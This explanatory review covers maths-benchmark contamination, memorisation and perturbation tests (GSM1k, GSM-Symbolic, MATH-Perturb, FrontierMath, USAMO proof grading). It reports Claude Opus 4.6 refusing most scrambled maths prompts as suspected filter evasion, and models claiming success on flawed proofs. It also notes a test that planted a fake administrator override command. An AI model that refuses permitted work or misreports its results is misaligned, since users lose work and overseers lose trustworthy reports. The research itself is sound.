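Synthetic data makes near-copies of test questions more likely. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models whose training data includes about 250 million maths problems, with solutions written by two other models. The developers used only the training portion of any existing collection that was split into training and test sets. This keeps out the official test questions, but it doesn't exclude a training problem that happens to restate one.

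### Memorising an answer and practising on near-copies

A model trained on a test question may memorize the answer, which doesn't help with other questions, or it may learn how to solve problems of that kind.

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) provides a clear case of memorisation. The researchers trained small models (34 million to 344 million parameters) from scratch, with different amounts of MATH's test questions in the training data. The contaminated models scored higher on those questions, but when the researchers reworded the questions or changed the numbers, scores fell to the level of uncontaminated models. Models this small can learn very little mathematics, so larger ones might benefit more from the same contamination.

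Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose just as much on the half the model had not trained on. Accuracy on TrueDetective, a related benchmark, stayed at 28% to 30%. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because the gain extends to new items of the same test but not to similar tests. However, guessing would score about 24% on TrueDetective, so that benchmark may have been too hard to show an improvement.

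The effect appeared even when reworded test questions made up a small share of the training data. The team estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples restate any given question in MBPP, a programming benchmark. At that rate, reworded MuSR items raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points in three small models on the half of the benchmark they hadn't practised. With MBPP, practice did carry over to a second programming test, where accuracy rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. These figures can't be applied directly to mathematics, but the mechanism could easily be the same.

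Whether practice inflates a score depends on what the score is used to show. GSM8K provides about 7,500 training problems, by the same writers as its test questions, for models to practise on, and the skills they learn this way are still genuine. But if the score is cited as evidence of general reasoning, practice on near-copies is a serious objection. Such practice is also harder to detect than memorisation, because it improves performance on new questions too.

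### A newly written twin of GSM8K

The most direct check for memorised answers is to write a second test as similar as possible to the first. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Annotators working for the data company Scale AI saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with a set number of steps, without help from any language model. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. The team also matched the size of the answers to those in GSM8K, because models tend to do worse with large numbers. The new test, GSM1k, contains 1,205 of the 2,108 drafted problems.

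Zhang and colleagues checked whether the new test, GSM1k, was harder than GSM8K, because even a slightly harder test would make every model look contaminated. People who tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five were right 21.83% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which are too old to have trained on GSM8K, also did about equally well on both tests, though models of that age solve few such problems.

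Between April and July 2024, the team tested the leading models and many smaller ones. Accuracy dropped by up to 8% from GSM8K to GSM1k. Nearly all models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new test, while GPT, Gemini and Claude models showed little or no drop. With this many questions, chance alone can produce a gap of about two points in either direction for a model that scores about 90%. The largest drops are therefore too big to be due to chance, but a leading model with no visible drop could still have gained a point or two from leaked questions.

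Even the models with large drops could do arithmetic. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, lost 6% but still solved more than half of the GSM1k problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

The leading models may have done well because their developers filtered their training data more carefully, or because a strong model learns the skill whether or not it has seen the test. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one of its models.

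The team also checked whether the drops came from leaked questions. A model usually gives a higher probability to text it has trained on, so they computed the average log-probability per character for the GSM8K test questions:

L = (1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here c is the number of characters, and p is the probability that the model gives to each token xᵢ given the tokens before it. Models with a higher L tended to have larger drops, but only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops and a fairly low L. The Llemma models had a high L and almost no drop, though their developers had found a few GSM8K questions in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collected practice data similar to GSM8K, or chose which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score, either of which would raise the score even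 if no test questions had leaked.

GSM1k can't rule out training on near-copies of GSM8K problems, because a model trained that way would do well on both tests. GSM1k itself may also be in the training data of newer models, since the team promised to publish it by June 2025.

### Completing a truncated question

Wu and colleagues looked for memorised text more directly, by giving models only the beginning of a question. One MATH-500 problem starts "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, supplied the exact missing words, "2²⁴ a perfect nth power?", although nobody could work out 2²⁴ from the opening. It then solved the problem correctly, answering 7. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of about the same size, produced a different question about divisors.

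The table gives the share of problems that each model completed word for word after seeing the first 60% of the text.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two columns on the right are the control, since those questions appeared after the Qwen2.5 models. If Qwen were just good at guessing how maths questions continue, it should have completed some of them. It did when the missing part was short. With only the last 20% of the text missing, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7% of the AIME 2025 questions and Llama completed 10.0%, presumably because competition questions often end in stock phrases. The evidence for memorisation therefore comes from the longer gaps.

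Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems when given 60% of the text, compared with 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. This comparison makes the evidence of contamination look stronger than it is, because that version of Llama got only 1.6% right even with the full question. The version that Meta trained to follow instructions, which is a fairer comparison, got 43.6% with the full question and 15.0% with the truncated one, so a model can answer a fair number of problems without the whole question. Qwen's rate on truncated questions is still more than three times as high.

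These results don't measure how much the leak raised Qwen's score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% on MATH-500 when given the full questions, but it may have been able to solve many of the problems even without having memorised them.

In reinforcement learning, a model normally gets a reward for each right answer and becomes more likely to produce similar responses. Researchers had found that Qwen's MATH-500 score rose even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues reproduced this, then repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps. On these, only rewarding right answers led to steady improvement. They conclude that random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve answers it had already memorised.

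This is plausible, but the new problems also differed from MATH-500 in being pure calculation with long decimal answers, and the reward gave partial credit for near misses. When trained with correct rewards, Qwen surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model, but Llama did not. Qwen had evidently memorised test questions, and it was also better than Llama at arithmetic.

A low completion rate is weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on the test questions. The base version of Qwen3-14B, before its developers trained it to act as an assistant, completed 43.6% of MATH-500 problems when given 60% of the text. The finished version completed only 7.4%. Since it was built on the base version, the later training seems to have made the contamination harder to detect with this method without removing it.

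Reinforcement learning also weakens probability-based checks. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that earlier stages of training raise the probability of the training text itself, while reinforcement learning rewards successful reasoning. A model may therefore not assign a higher probability to the wording of a question it saw during reinforcement learning. In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) got better results by examining a model's internal states, which outsiders can do only with open-weight models.

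### Fresh competitions

A question written after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data. MathArena, a project by Balunovic and colleagues, therefore tests models on new competitions within hours or days of the event. Each model answers every question four times, and the leaderboard flags any model released after the competition.

The team looked for contamination in AIME 2024 by comparing each model's scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams. One exam might be harder than the other, so they used human results to account for difficulty. A model that matched the top 10% of students in 2025, for example, should have matched about the top 10% in 2024. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher than expected on the 2024 exam, and QwQ-Preview-32B, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team, scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent student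 competition whose questions are less likely to be in training data.

Each exam has so few questions that the standard error of the difference between two years is about 10 points for a model that scores around 80%, so a 10-point gap in one model could easily be chance. The same gap in many models is not independent confirmation, because they all answered the same 60 questions, some of which might suit models better than students. Contamination is still the most likely explanation, given the contrast with HMMT and the size of QwQ's gap.

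New competitions can also include problems that resemble older ones. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found similar versions of 8 AIME 2025 problems and 1 HMMT 2025 problem. Most were among the easier problems, and the team judged that they didn't affect the overall results.

Strong models still did very well. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% over four final-answer competitions from 2025, including 95.0% on AIME, where the top 1% of human participants scored 84.4%. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after all four competitions, so it may have seen the problems in training. MathArena has since grown from 162 problems to the 1,734 items that Stanford's AIMS database lists for Balunovic and colleagues.

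The AIME of February 2026 allows a cleaner comparison. GPT-5 nano, which was already on MathArena's 2025 leaderboard with 85.0% on AIME 2025, scored 76.7% on the 2026 exam in the Inspect test described earlier, a drop of about one standard error. GLM-4.7, an open-weight model from late 2025, scored 91.8% on AIME 2026 in the tests that *K2-Horizon* reports. Its weights were public before the exam, so later training could not have added the questions. The largest K2-Horizon model scored 92.5%, but it came out nine months after the exam.

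### Visible and held-out questions on FrontierMath

Testers can withhold some of a benchmark's questions from a model's developer, then compare the model's scores on the withheld and visible questions. A model trained on the visible questions should do better on those. Akhtar and colleagues found that private test sets gave no measurable protection against saturation, but a partly private test still allows this comparison.

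OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems that Epoch AI runs. OpenAI has all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, while the other 53 solutions are held out. In Tier 4, the hardest part, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI withholds both the problems and the solutions for the other 20.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in Tiers 1–3, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others, a difference in the direction contamination would predict. In Tier 4, the difference was in the opposite direction, with the model solving 25% of the visible problems and 55% of the held-out ones. Neither difference was statistically significant.

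The Tier 4 percentages correspond to 7 of 28 and 11 of 20 problems. The standard error of the held-out score is

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 20) ≈ 0.11

Two standard errors either side of 55% give a range of about 33% to 77%. The same calculation for the visible problems gives 9% to 41%, so the ranges overlap. A rough interval for the difference just excludes zero, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

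Tiers 1–3 have more problems, but only 53 lack solutions, which limits the precision of the comparison. The ten-point difference has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the true advantage could be anywhere from −5 to 25 points. At scores near 50%, each group would need about 200 problems for a ten-point gap to reach two standard errors.

The held-out problems may also be easier for models, which could conceal a benefit from seeing the others. GPT-5 Pro, an earlier model, solved eight Tier 4 problems at least once in two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight were among the 20 held-out problems. Comparing the results with those of models from companies that have seen none of the problems would help separate the two effects.

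Even when a benchmark keeps a problem private, a way to solve it may already be published. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved. In a preliminary analysis, Epoch AI found that the model had apparently come across a 2011 preprint, which the problem's author hadn't known about, and used it to skip much of the intended work. FrontierMath allows web searches, so this wasn't cheating, but the problem required less original work than its author intended.

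### How much contamination can explain

For leading models, memorised answers probably add only a few points to scores on GSM8K and AIME, though that is enough to change the order at the top of a saturated leaderboard. The best models of 2024 did about as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K. GLM-4.7, which was not the strongest model of its time, scored above 90% on an exam that didn't exist when the model was released.

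Contamination can explain much more of the scores of smaller models and models specialised in maths. The scores of some dropped by up to 8% on GSM1k, and several had an apparent advantage of 10 to 20 points on AIME 2024. Contamination could explain an even larger share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, so a MATH-500 score from that model family is poor evidence for any claim about reasoning or a new training method.

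Training on near-copies of test questions is much harder to rule out than training on the questions themselves, even for the leading models. New AIME questions resemble old ones in style and method, so a high score on a new exam doesn't show whether a model has a broader skill or has only trained on competition problems.

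## What happens when familiar problems are slightly changed

Someone who understands a solution can repeat it with other names and numbers and ignore an irrelevant sentence. SVAMP and the sibling problem about Alice exposed weaknesses in older models by varying simple problems.

After a slight change to a familiar problem, called a perturbation, a model may score lower because it relied on a shortcut, because the new problem is harder, or by chance. The argument over GSM-Symbolic, the best-known test of this kind, is largely about which explanation is right.

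### Turning a problem into a template

The invented baker problem, in which a baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 in the morning, can serve as an example. Replacing its details with variables gives a template:

> *Name* fills *t* trays with *r* *items* each. She sells *s* of them in the morning and half of the rest in the afternoon. How many does she have left?

The answer is (t × r − s) / 2. The numbers have to meet some conditions: t × r must be larger than s, and the difference must be even, or the baker ends up with half a roll. A program can then produce as many variants as anyone wants, such as these two:

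> Maria fills 8 trays with 15 buns each. She sells 64 of them in the morning and half of the rest in the afternoon. How many does she have left? (28)

> Aisha fills 7 trays with 18 muffins each. She sells 36 of them in the morning and half of the rest in the afternoon. How many does she have left? (45)

For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, mostly at Apple, wrote templates like this for 100 randomly chosen GSM8K test questions. They generated 50 variants of each, making 50 tests of 100 questions. They manually reviewed ten variants per template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had solved. They tested four OpenAI models and 21 open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters.

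They also made the questions longer. In one template, the task is to calculate the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs less per minute after the first ten minutes. A longer version adds another price cut after 25 minutes, and the longest adds a 25% discount on bills over $10. In the last set of questions, the team inserted a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table shows the accuracy for six of the models.

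| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 81.1% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
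| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 23.3% | 8.9% | 11.2% |

Changing the names and numbers in the questions lowered most models' scores by a few points, and changing the numbers had the larger effect. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that some original questions had leaked into training data. They also hypothesised that "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data.

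Lower accuracy on problems with added clauses is weak evidence of pattern matching, because longer problems are harder for people too. Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that the drop was a sign of pattern matching because accuracy fell faster than the number of steps grew. But they acknowledge that a clause doesn't always add exactly one step, and the clauses aren't equally hard. In the phone example, the second added clause is a discount that applies only under a condition. The best model at the time, o1-preview, lost almost no accuracy on the longer problems.

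### Sentences that don't matter

Adding irrelevant clauses to the problems caused the largest drops in accuracy. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

With an irrelevant clause added, Phi-3-mini lost 67 points compared with the original questions, and even o1-preview lost 19. To make the task easier, the team put eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt, all without the irrelevant clause. Several models still did no better, although some weaker ones improved a lot. These results are the paper's best evidence that 2024 models turned phrases into operations without checking whether the operations made sense.

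Some of these questions are less fair than the one about kiwis. One is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. In the answer key, the donation makes no difference, but both o1 models left out the donated items. A careful person might do the same, because "if" suggests that the donation matters. The paper has no scores for people, so it's hard to know how many of the lost points were real mistakes.

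Two years later, Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, inserted irrelevant sentences into the same 100 GSM8K questions. The scores with these sentences give more weight to questions whose text changed more:

| Model | Unchanged questions | With irrelevant sentences |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 94.7% |
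| GPT-4o-mini | 89.3% | 68.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3% | 72.9% |

GPT-4o-mini did badly in both studies, while the extra sentences barely affected the two stronger models. This test differs from the 2024 one, however, because a language model wrote the sentences and an automatic judge rejected any that it did not classify as irrelevant. This probably removed the sentences most likely to mislead a model, such as the one about the donated loaves.

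### Why 5,000 variants are not 5,000 questions

GSM-Symbolic has 5,000 variants but only 100 kinds of question, with fifty variants of each. A pupil who can't do percentages will get all fifty versions of a percentage question wrong, and another fifty would reveal nothing about the rest of the pupil's mathematics. Each kind also has only one original, so any comparison between originals and variants depends on 100 original answers, however many variants there are.

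Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran the test on 20 of the open-weight models. One of them, Gemma 2 9B, scored 69.0% on the originals and averaged 61.1% on the variants, a gap of 7.9 points. Its scores on the 50 variant tests had a standard deviation of 3.36 points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had used a one-sample t-test, which treats the score on the originals as an exact number. Only the average over the 50 variant tests then has any uncertainty, and its standard error is tiny:

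3.36 / √50 ≈ 0.48 points

By this method Gemma's gap is more than 16 standard errors, which looks overwhelming. But the original questions are also just one test of 100 questions, and luck affects that score about as much as it affects the score on any one variant test. A rough calculation that includes this gives

√(3.36² + 0.48²) ≈ 3.4 points

Now the gap is only 2.3 standard errors, a little above the usual threshold of about two.

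The re-analysis handles this with a mixed-effects model, which gives each question its own difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × V + u

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, and V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. The random effect u is the same for an original and all its variants but differs between questions. The main quantity of interest is b, which is negative if a language model does worse on variants than on originals of the same difficulty. To find out how much b depends on the choice of questions, Długosz and colleagues drew 100 times at random from the 100 original questions, allowing repeats, and kept each question together with its variants. They fitted the statistical model to this new sample and repeated the procedure 2,000 times.

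Eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant drop. With 20 tests at the usual threshold, about one model would show a significant change by chance even if none had really changed. After a correction for this, only Phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, was still significant.

The other 19 models may also have been affected. In the re-run, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, with an average drop of 5.3 points. So many declines would be extremely unlikely by chance if the models' results were independent, but all the models answered the same questions. If the originals happened to be slightly easier than their variants, every model would score lower on the variants. There was probably a small general drop, but 100 originals are too few to measure it for each model or to say what caused it.

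Mirzadeh and colleagues now acknowledge in an appendix that their score drops are not statistically significant under the assumptions of an earlier critique by Desi Ivanova and two co-authors. They stand by their own assumptions and don't think extensive significance testing adds much to the paper.

The re-run also casts doubt on some of the original figures. For both Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, the 2024 results list identical variant scores, down to the standard deviation, for the base model and the version trained to follow instructions. Długosz and colleagues got very different scores for the two versions, 47.4% and 69.9% for Llama and 47.7% and 22.8% for Gemma, so the identical figures are probably a copying mistake. This matters because the largest drop from new names and numbers in the 2024 results, 24.4 points for the base Gemma 7B, was only 0.3 points in the re-run. Other scores differed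 too, perhaps because the developers had since updated the models.

### Bigger numbers and different weaknesses

The variants also contain larger numbers than the originals. The 2024 paper says that the range of numbers "does not increase significantly", but a test comparing the two distributions found a clear shift. To check whether it mattered, Długosz and colleagues gave each question a score for the size of its numbers:

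γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

The sum includes every whole number written as digits in the question. The baker problem has a γ of about 3.56, and Maria's version has 3.89. When the team added γ to the statistical model, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight language models. A drop can lose significance without disappearing, so γ explains at most part of it.

The researchers next changed the prompt to see which part of the task was difficult for each of the eight models. When Phi-2 had to write a short Python program, which the computer then ran, it scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants, so its earlier 20-point drop disappeared. Phi-2 could work out which operations to use but had been making mistakes in the calculations, so for this model, at least, the drop is weak evidence about reasoning.

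The team found no better explanation for the drops in Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, than patterns learned in training. These drops were significant only with the standard GSM8K prompt. When the prompt asked the model to list the given quantities before solving the problem, Gemma scored 72.0% on the originals and 71.2% on the variants.

Llama 3 8B had trouble with the new formats themselves. Its score on the original problems fell from 55% to 21% when the solved examples in the prompt were reworded, and it often gave no answer.

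The explanation for the smallest model, Gemma 2B, is less convincing. Its drop on the variants disappeared when the prompt asked for a list of quantities, and the team suggests that without the list, the model fails to match each number to what it describes. But the drop disappeared mostly because the model got worse at the original questions. Compared with a prompt that was only reworded, the list prompt lowered its score on the originals from 21% to 12% and raised its score on the variants only from 10.9% to 14.5%.

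Writing code isn't a general remedy either. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compared methods on GSM-Symbolic and found that the least robust was one in which the model writes a program and the computer does the arithmetic. A likely reason is that the model already did arithmetic at this level reliably in its written steps. If the model misreads the question, the program computes the wrong thing.

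The re-analysis weakens the claim that changing names and numbers exposes a lack of reasoning, but it doesn't refute the whole 2024 paper. It doesn't cover the longer questions or those with irrelevant clauses, and it leaves out OpenAI's four models, mainly because of cost. None of the models it includes has more than 27 billion parameters.

### When the old method stops working

In GSM-Symbolic the solution method never changes, so a model that has memorised the method can still do well. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests for this kind of memorisation. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH. One version makes a simple change, usually to the numbers, so the original method still works. The other makes a hard change, which alters the text about as little but makes the original method fail. Both versions have a different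 answer from the original, so a model can't solve them by repeating a memorised answer.

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

Of the problems given simple changes, 164 come from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set, which makes the test problems a useful control. MetaMath-13B, a model specialised in mathematics, solved 32.3% of the original training problems but only 7.3% of their simple variants. On the test problems, it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the variants. Harder variants should have lowered its score on both groups, so a drop only on problems it had probably practised is strong evidence of memorisation. Llama 3.1 8B had a smaller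 drop on the training problems, from 45.1% to 35.4%, and its score rose slightly on the test problems.

The PhD students designed the hard versions to require deeper mathematics, so people would score lower on them too. The size of the drop therefore doesn't show whether a model used a shortcut, but its wrong answers can. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. This is true in a third of the consecutive seatings, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. It got the problem right in 10 of 20 tries, and about three of its ten mistakes were of this kind.

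Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models, looking for assumptions or techniques carried over from the original problems that no longer applied. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to this cause. For o1-mini, such errors would account for about half of the 16 points it lost, though 20 answers give only a rough estimate. The rest of the drop would come from harder mathematics.

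The researchers also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped nearly every model with the simple variants. With the hard variants, it corrected some answers but spoiled others, evidently because the example made models more likely to copy a method that no longer worked. Most models gained less than five points on these variants.

A drop in score is therefore good evidence of a shortcut when the new problem is no harder than the old one, as with MetaMath's training problems, or when the wrong answers fit the old problem, as with 1/12. When the new version has bigger numbers, more steps or deeper mathematics, a lower score alone shows only that the model does worse on harder problems.

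Huang and colleagues also didn't let models run code, because a short program can solve many of the hard variants by trying every possibility. A model that could run code might do well on them without noticing that the old method no longer worked.

### Scrambled questions and stronger models

Another approach is to keep the mathematics the same and change only how the text looks. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 such changes to the AIME exams of 2024 and 2025. For example, they reversed the letters in every word, alternated the words of two different problems, or wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid. A program can undo every change, and the prompt explained the decoding rule where a model needed one.

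GPT-5.4's score fell by 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Open-weight models lost far more. Qwen3-30B dropped by 47% and Nemotron-7B by 53%, and some models solved no problems when the letters of two problems alternated. The layout affected even Gemini, which scored 99% on AIME 2024 when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns.

Golikov and colleagues conclude that the reasoning of open-weight models depends too much on normal formatting. A simpler explanation, that these models have trouble decoding the altered text, fits the results at least as well. The models coped fairly well with changes that left words whole, such as swapping a word for its opposite and defining the swap. Their scores collapsed mainly when the change broke words into single letters, which is hard for a model that reads text in longer tokens. Answers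 were also limited to 32,000 tokens, and any that ran out of space counted as wrong, so a model could fail because decoding used up the space it needed for the mathematics.

The small drops in score for GPT-5.4 and Gemini show that these models can answer questions that aren't in their familiar form. The models could still be recalling memorised answers, because decoding the text recovers the original AIME question, and both exams were public long before the test.

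Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, about as much as the 7-billion-parameter Nemotron, because it refused to answer most of the prompts with scrambled symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified these prompts as attempts to get forbidden instructions past them. A reader who saw only the average could mistake the refusals for an inability to do mathematics when the text looks odd.

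Ordinary changes to easy questions do little harm to the accuracy of fairly strong models. Besides the irrelevant sentences, Golsefid tried rewording, typing errors, new formatting and padding, each at up to five strengths. The full set has 4,473 altered questions. On all these changes, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept at least 80% of their normal accuracy even at the highest strength. GPT-4o-mini fell below that level with padding and with irrelevant sentences, and Phi-4-mini did so with typing errors.

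Two further changes worsened all four models' performance. One added instructions that conflicted with the problem, in the most extreme case a fake administrator's command to override it. The other made the question impossible to answer. When a question had an impossible premise, Phi-4-mini, the weakest model on the normal questions, pointed this out 47% of the time. The other three did so only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise calculated a number.

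These failures matter to users, but they're poor evidence about mathematical skill. A model that follows a planted command may still be able to solve the problem. The prompt also told every model to return a final number in a fixed format, which discourages replies that no such number exists.

### Olympiad problems with templates

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to apply the template method to much harder problems. AIMO is the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a series of competitions for AI systems. The organisers plan to collect 180 olympiad-level problems, half of them never published online. For each one, mathematicians write a template and a short program that computes the answer from the inputs. The organisers can then reword the problem, rename its variables, change its setting, or add typos and distractions. Experts also write trickier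 versions, including some with no solution.

The paper lists examples of large drops in accuracy. Rewording a geometry problem about a triangle reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and typing errors in another problem reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 10% on a version with no solution.

These examples don't show how common such drops are, because the organisers selected them. All the percentages are multiples of ten, which suggests ten attempts per version. If so, GPT-5.2's drop from ten correct answers to six could be chance (p ≈ 0.09, Fisher's exact test), and Gemini's drop from six to three easily could be (p ≈ 0.37). Qwen's drop is far too large to be chance, but that version tests whether a model notices a contradiction, which is a different skill from solving the problem.

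Contestants have to predict, partly from a model's internal states, whether the model will still solve a problem after such changes. This is difficult. For one small open-weight model, the organisers' own methods were right 58% and 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The labels that contestants try to predict have a weakness of their own. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) sets out the rule behind them. It applies to problems that a model always solves in their original form, and it uses the largest drop across seven kinds of change:

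Δ = max (accuracy on the original − accuracy on the changed version)

The model's solution counts as robust if Δ is at most 10 points and as "spurious" if it is at least 25. Problems in between get no label. Because Δ is the largest of seven drops, chance alone can make it large. Suppose a model solves every version of a problem 90% of the time, and the testers make ten attempts at each. If it solves the original in all ten attempts, it still has about a 40% chance of scoring seven or less on at least one of the seven changed versions. The rule would then label its solution spurious, although the changes had no effect on it.

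## What is missed when only the final answer is graded

The tests with altered problems keep the usual grading, in which a program compares one number or expression with an answer key. This method gives a correct guess the same score as a proof. It also relies on every question having an answer and every key being correct, but many benchmarks contain both unanswerable questions and incorrect keys.

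### Right answers without a proof

Suppose a solver has to find the sum of the first 100 odd numbers. The solver tries small cases, gets 1, 4, 9 and 16, notices that these are squares, and correctly answers 10,000. Next, the solver has to find the largest number of regions a circle can be divided into by joining every pair of six points on it with straight lines. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, so the solver answers 32, but the correct answer is 31. The solver proved nothing in either case, but still gets full marks for the first problem if only the final answer is graded.

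Olympiads grade the whole argument. In March 2025, *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), for which students qualify partly through AIME. The study eventually covered 11 models, each with four attempts per problem. Two experts graded every solution from 0 to 7, so a perfect total was 42.

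The best model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that came out two months after the exam, averaged 12.6 points, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 10.3, o3 got 9.1 and o4-mini got 8.0, although Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were close to saturating AIME. The other seven models averaged 2.0 points or fewer, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks.

The models' calculations were mostly sound. Their most common errors were logical, such as steps that didn't follow, and o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them trivial. Models also extended patterns from small cases to all cases without proof, as the solver did with the circle. People who fail an olympiad problem usually know it, but the models almost always claimed success. In two attempts, however, o3 reported that it couldn't give a rigorous solution.

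USAMO problems are also harder than AIME problems, so low scores on them don't by themselves show that the models' AIME answers rested on bad reasoning. Training on final answers may itself cause mistakes. One of the six problems asks for all positive integers k that make a certain expression a whole number. In one attempt, the model QwQ correctly worked out that the answer is every even k, but put only 2 in its answer box. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to its training, which rewards a single boxed answer.

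### From 5% to 98% in a year

These scores were soon out of date. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which also has six proof problems worth seven points each. According to Willison's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, both scored 35 out of 42, solving the first five problems and failing the sixth. They wrote their solutions in ordinary language. Only Google officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), and the IMO certified its result. OpenAI had three former IMO medallists grade its solutions, GDN Online reported, so its score had less independent support.

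Publicly available models caught up within a year. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of MathArena, which tests models on new competitions. The table compares scores on MathArena's retired final-answer tests, some much harder than AIME, with scores for proofs on the 2026 USAMO.

| Model | Final answers | USAMO 2026 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
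| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |

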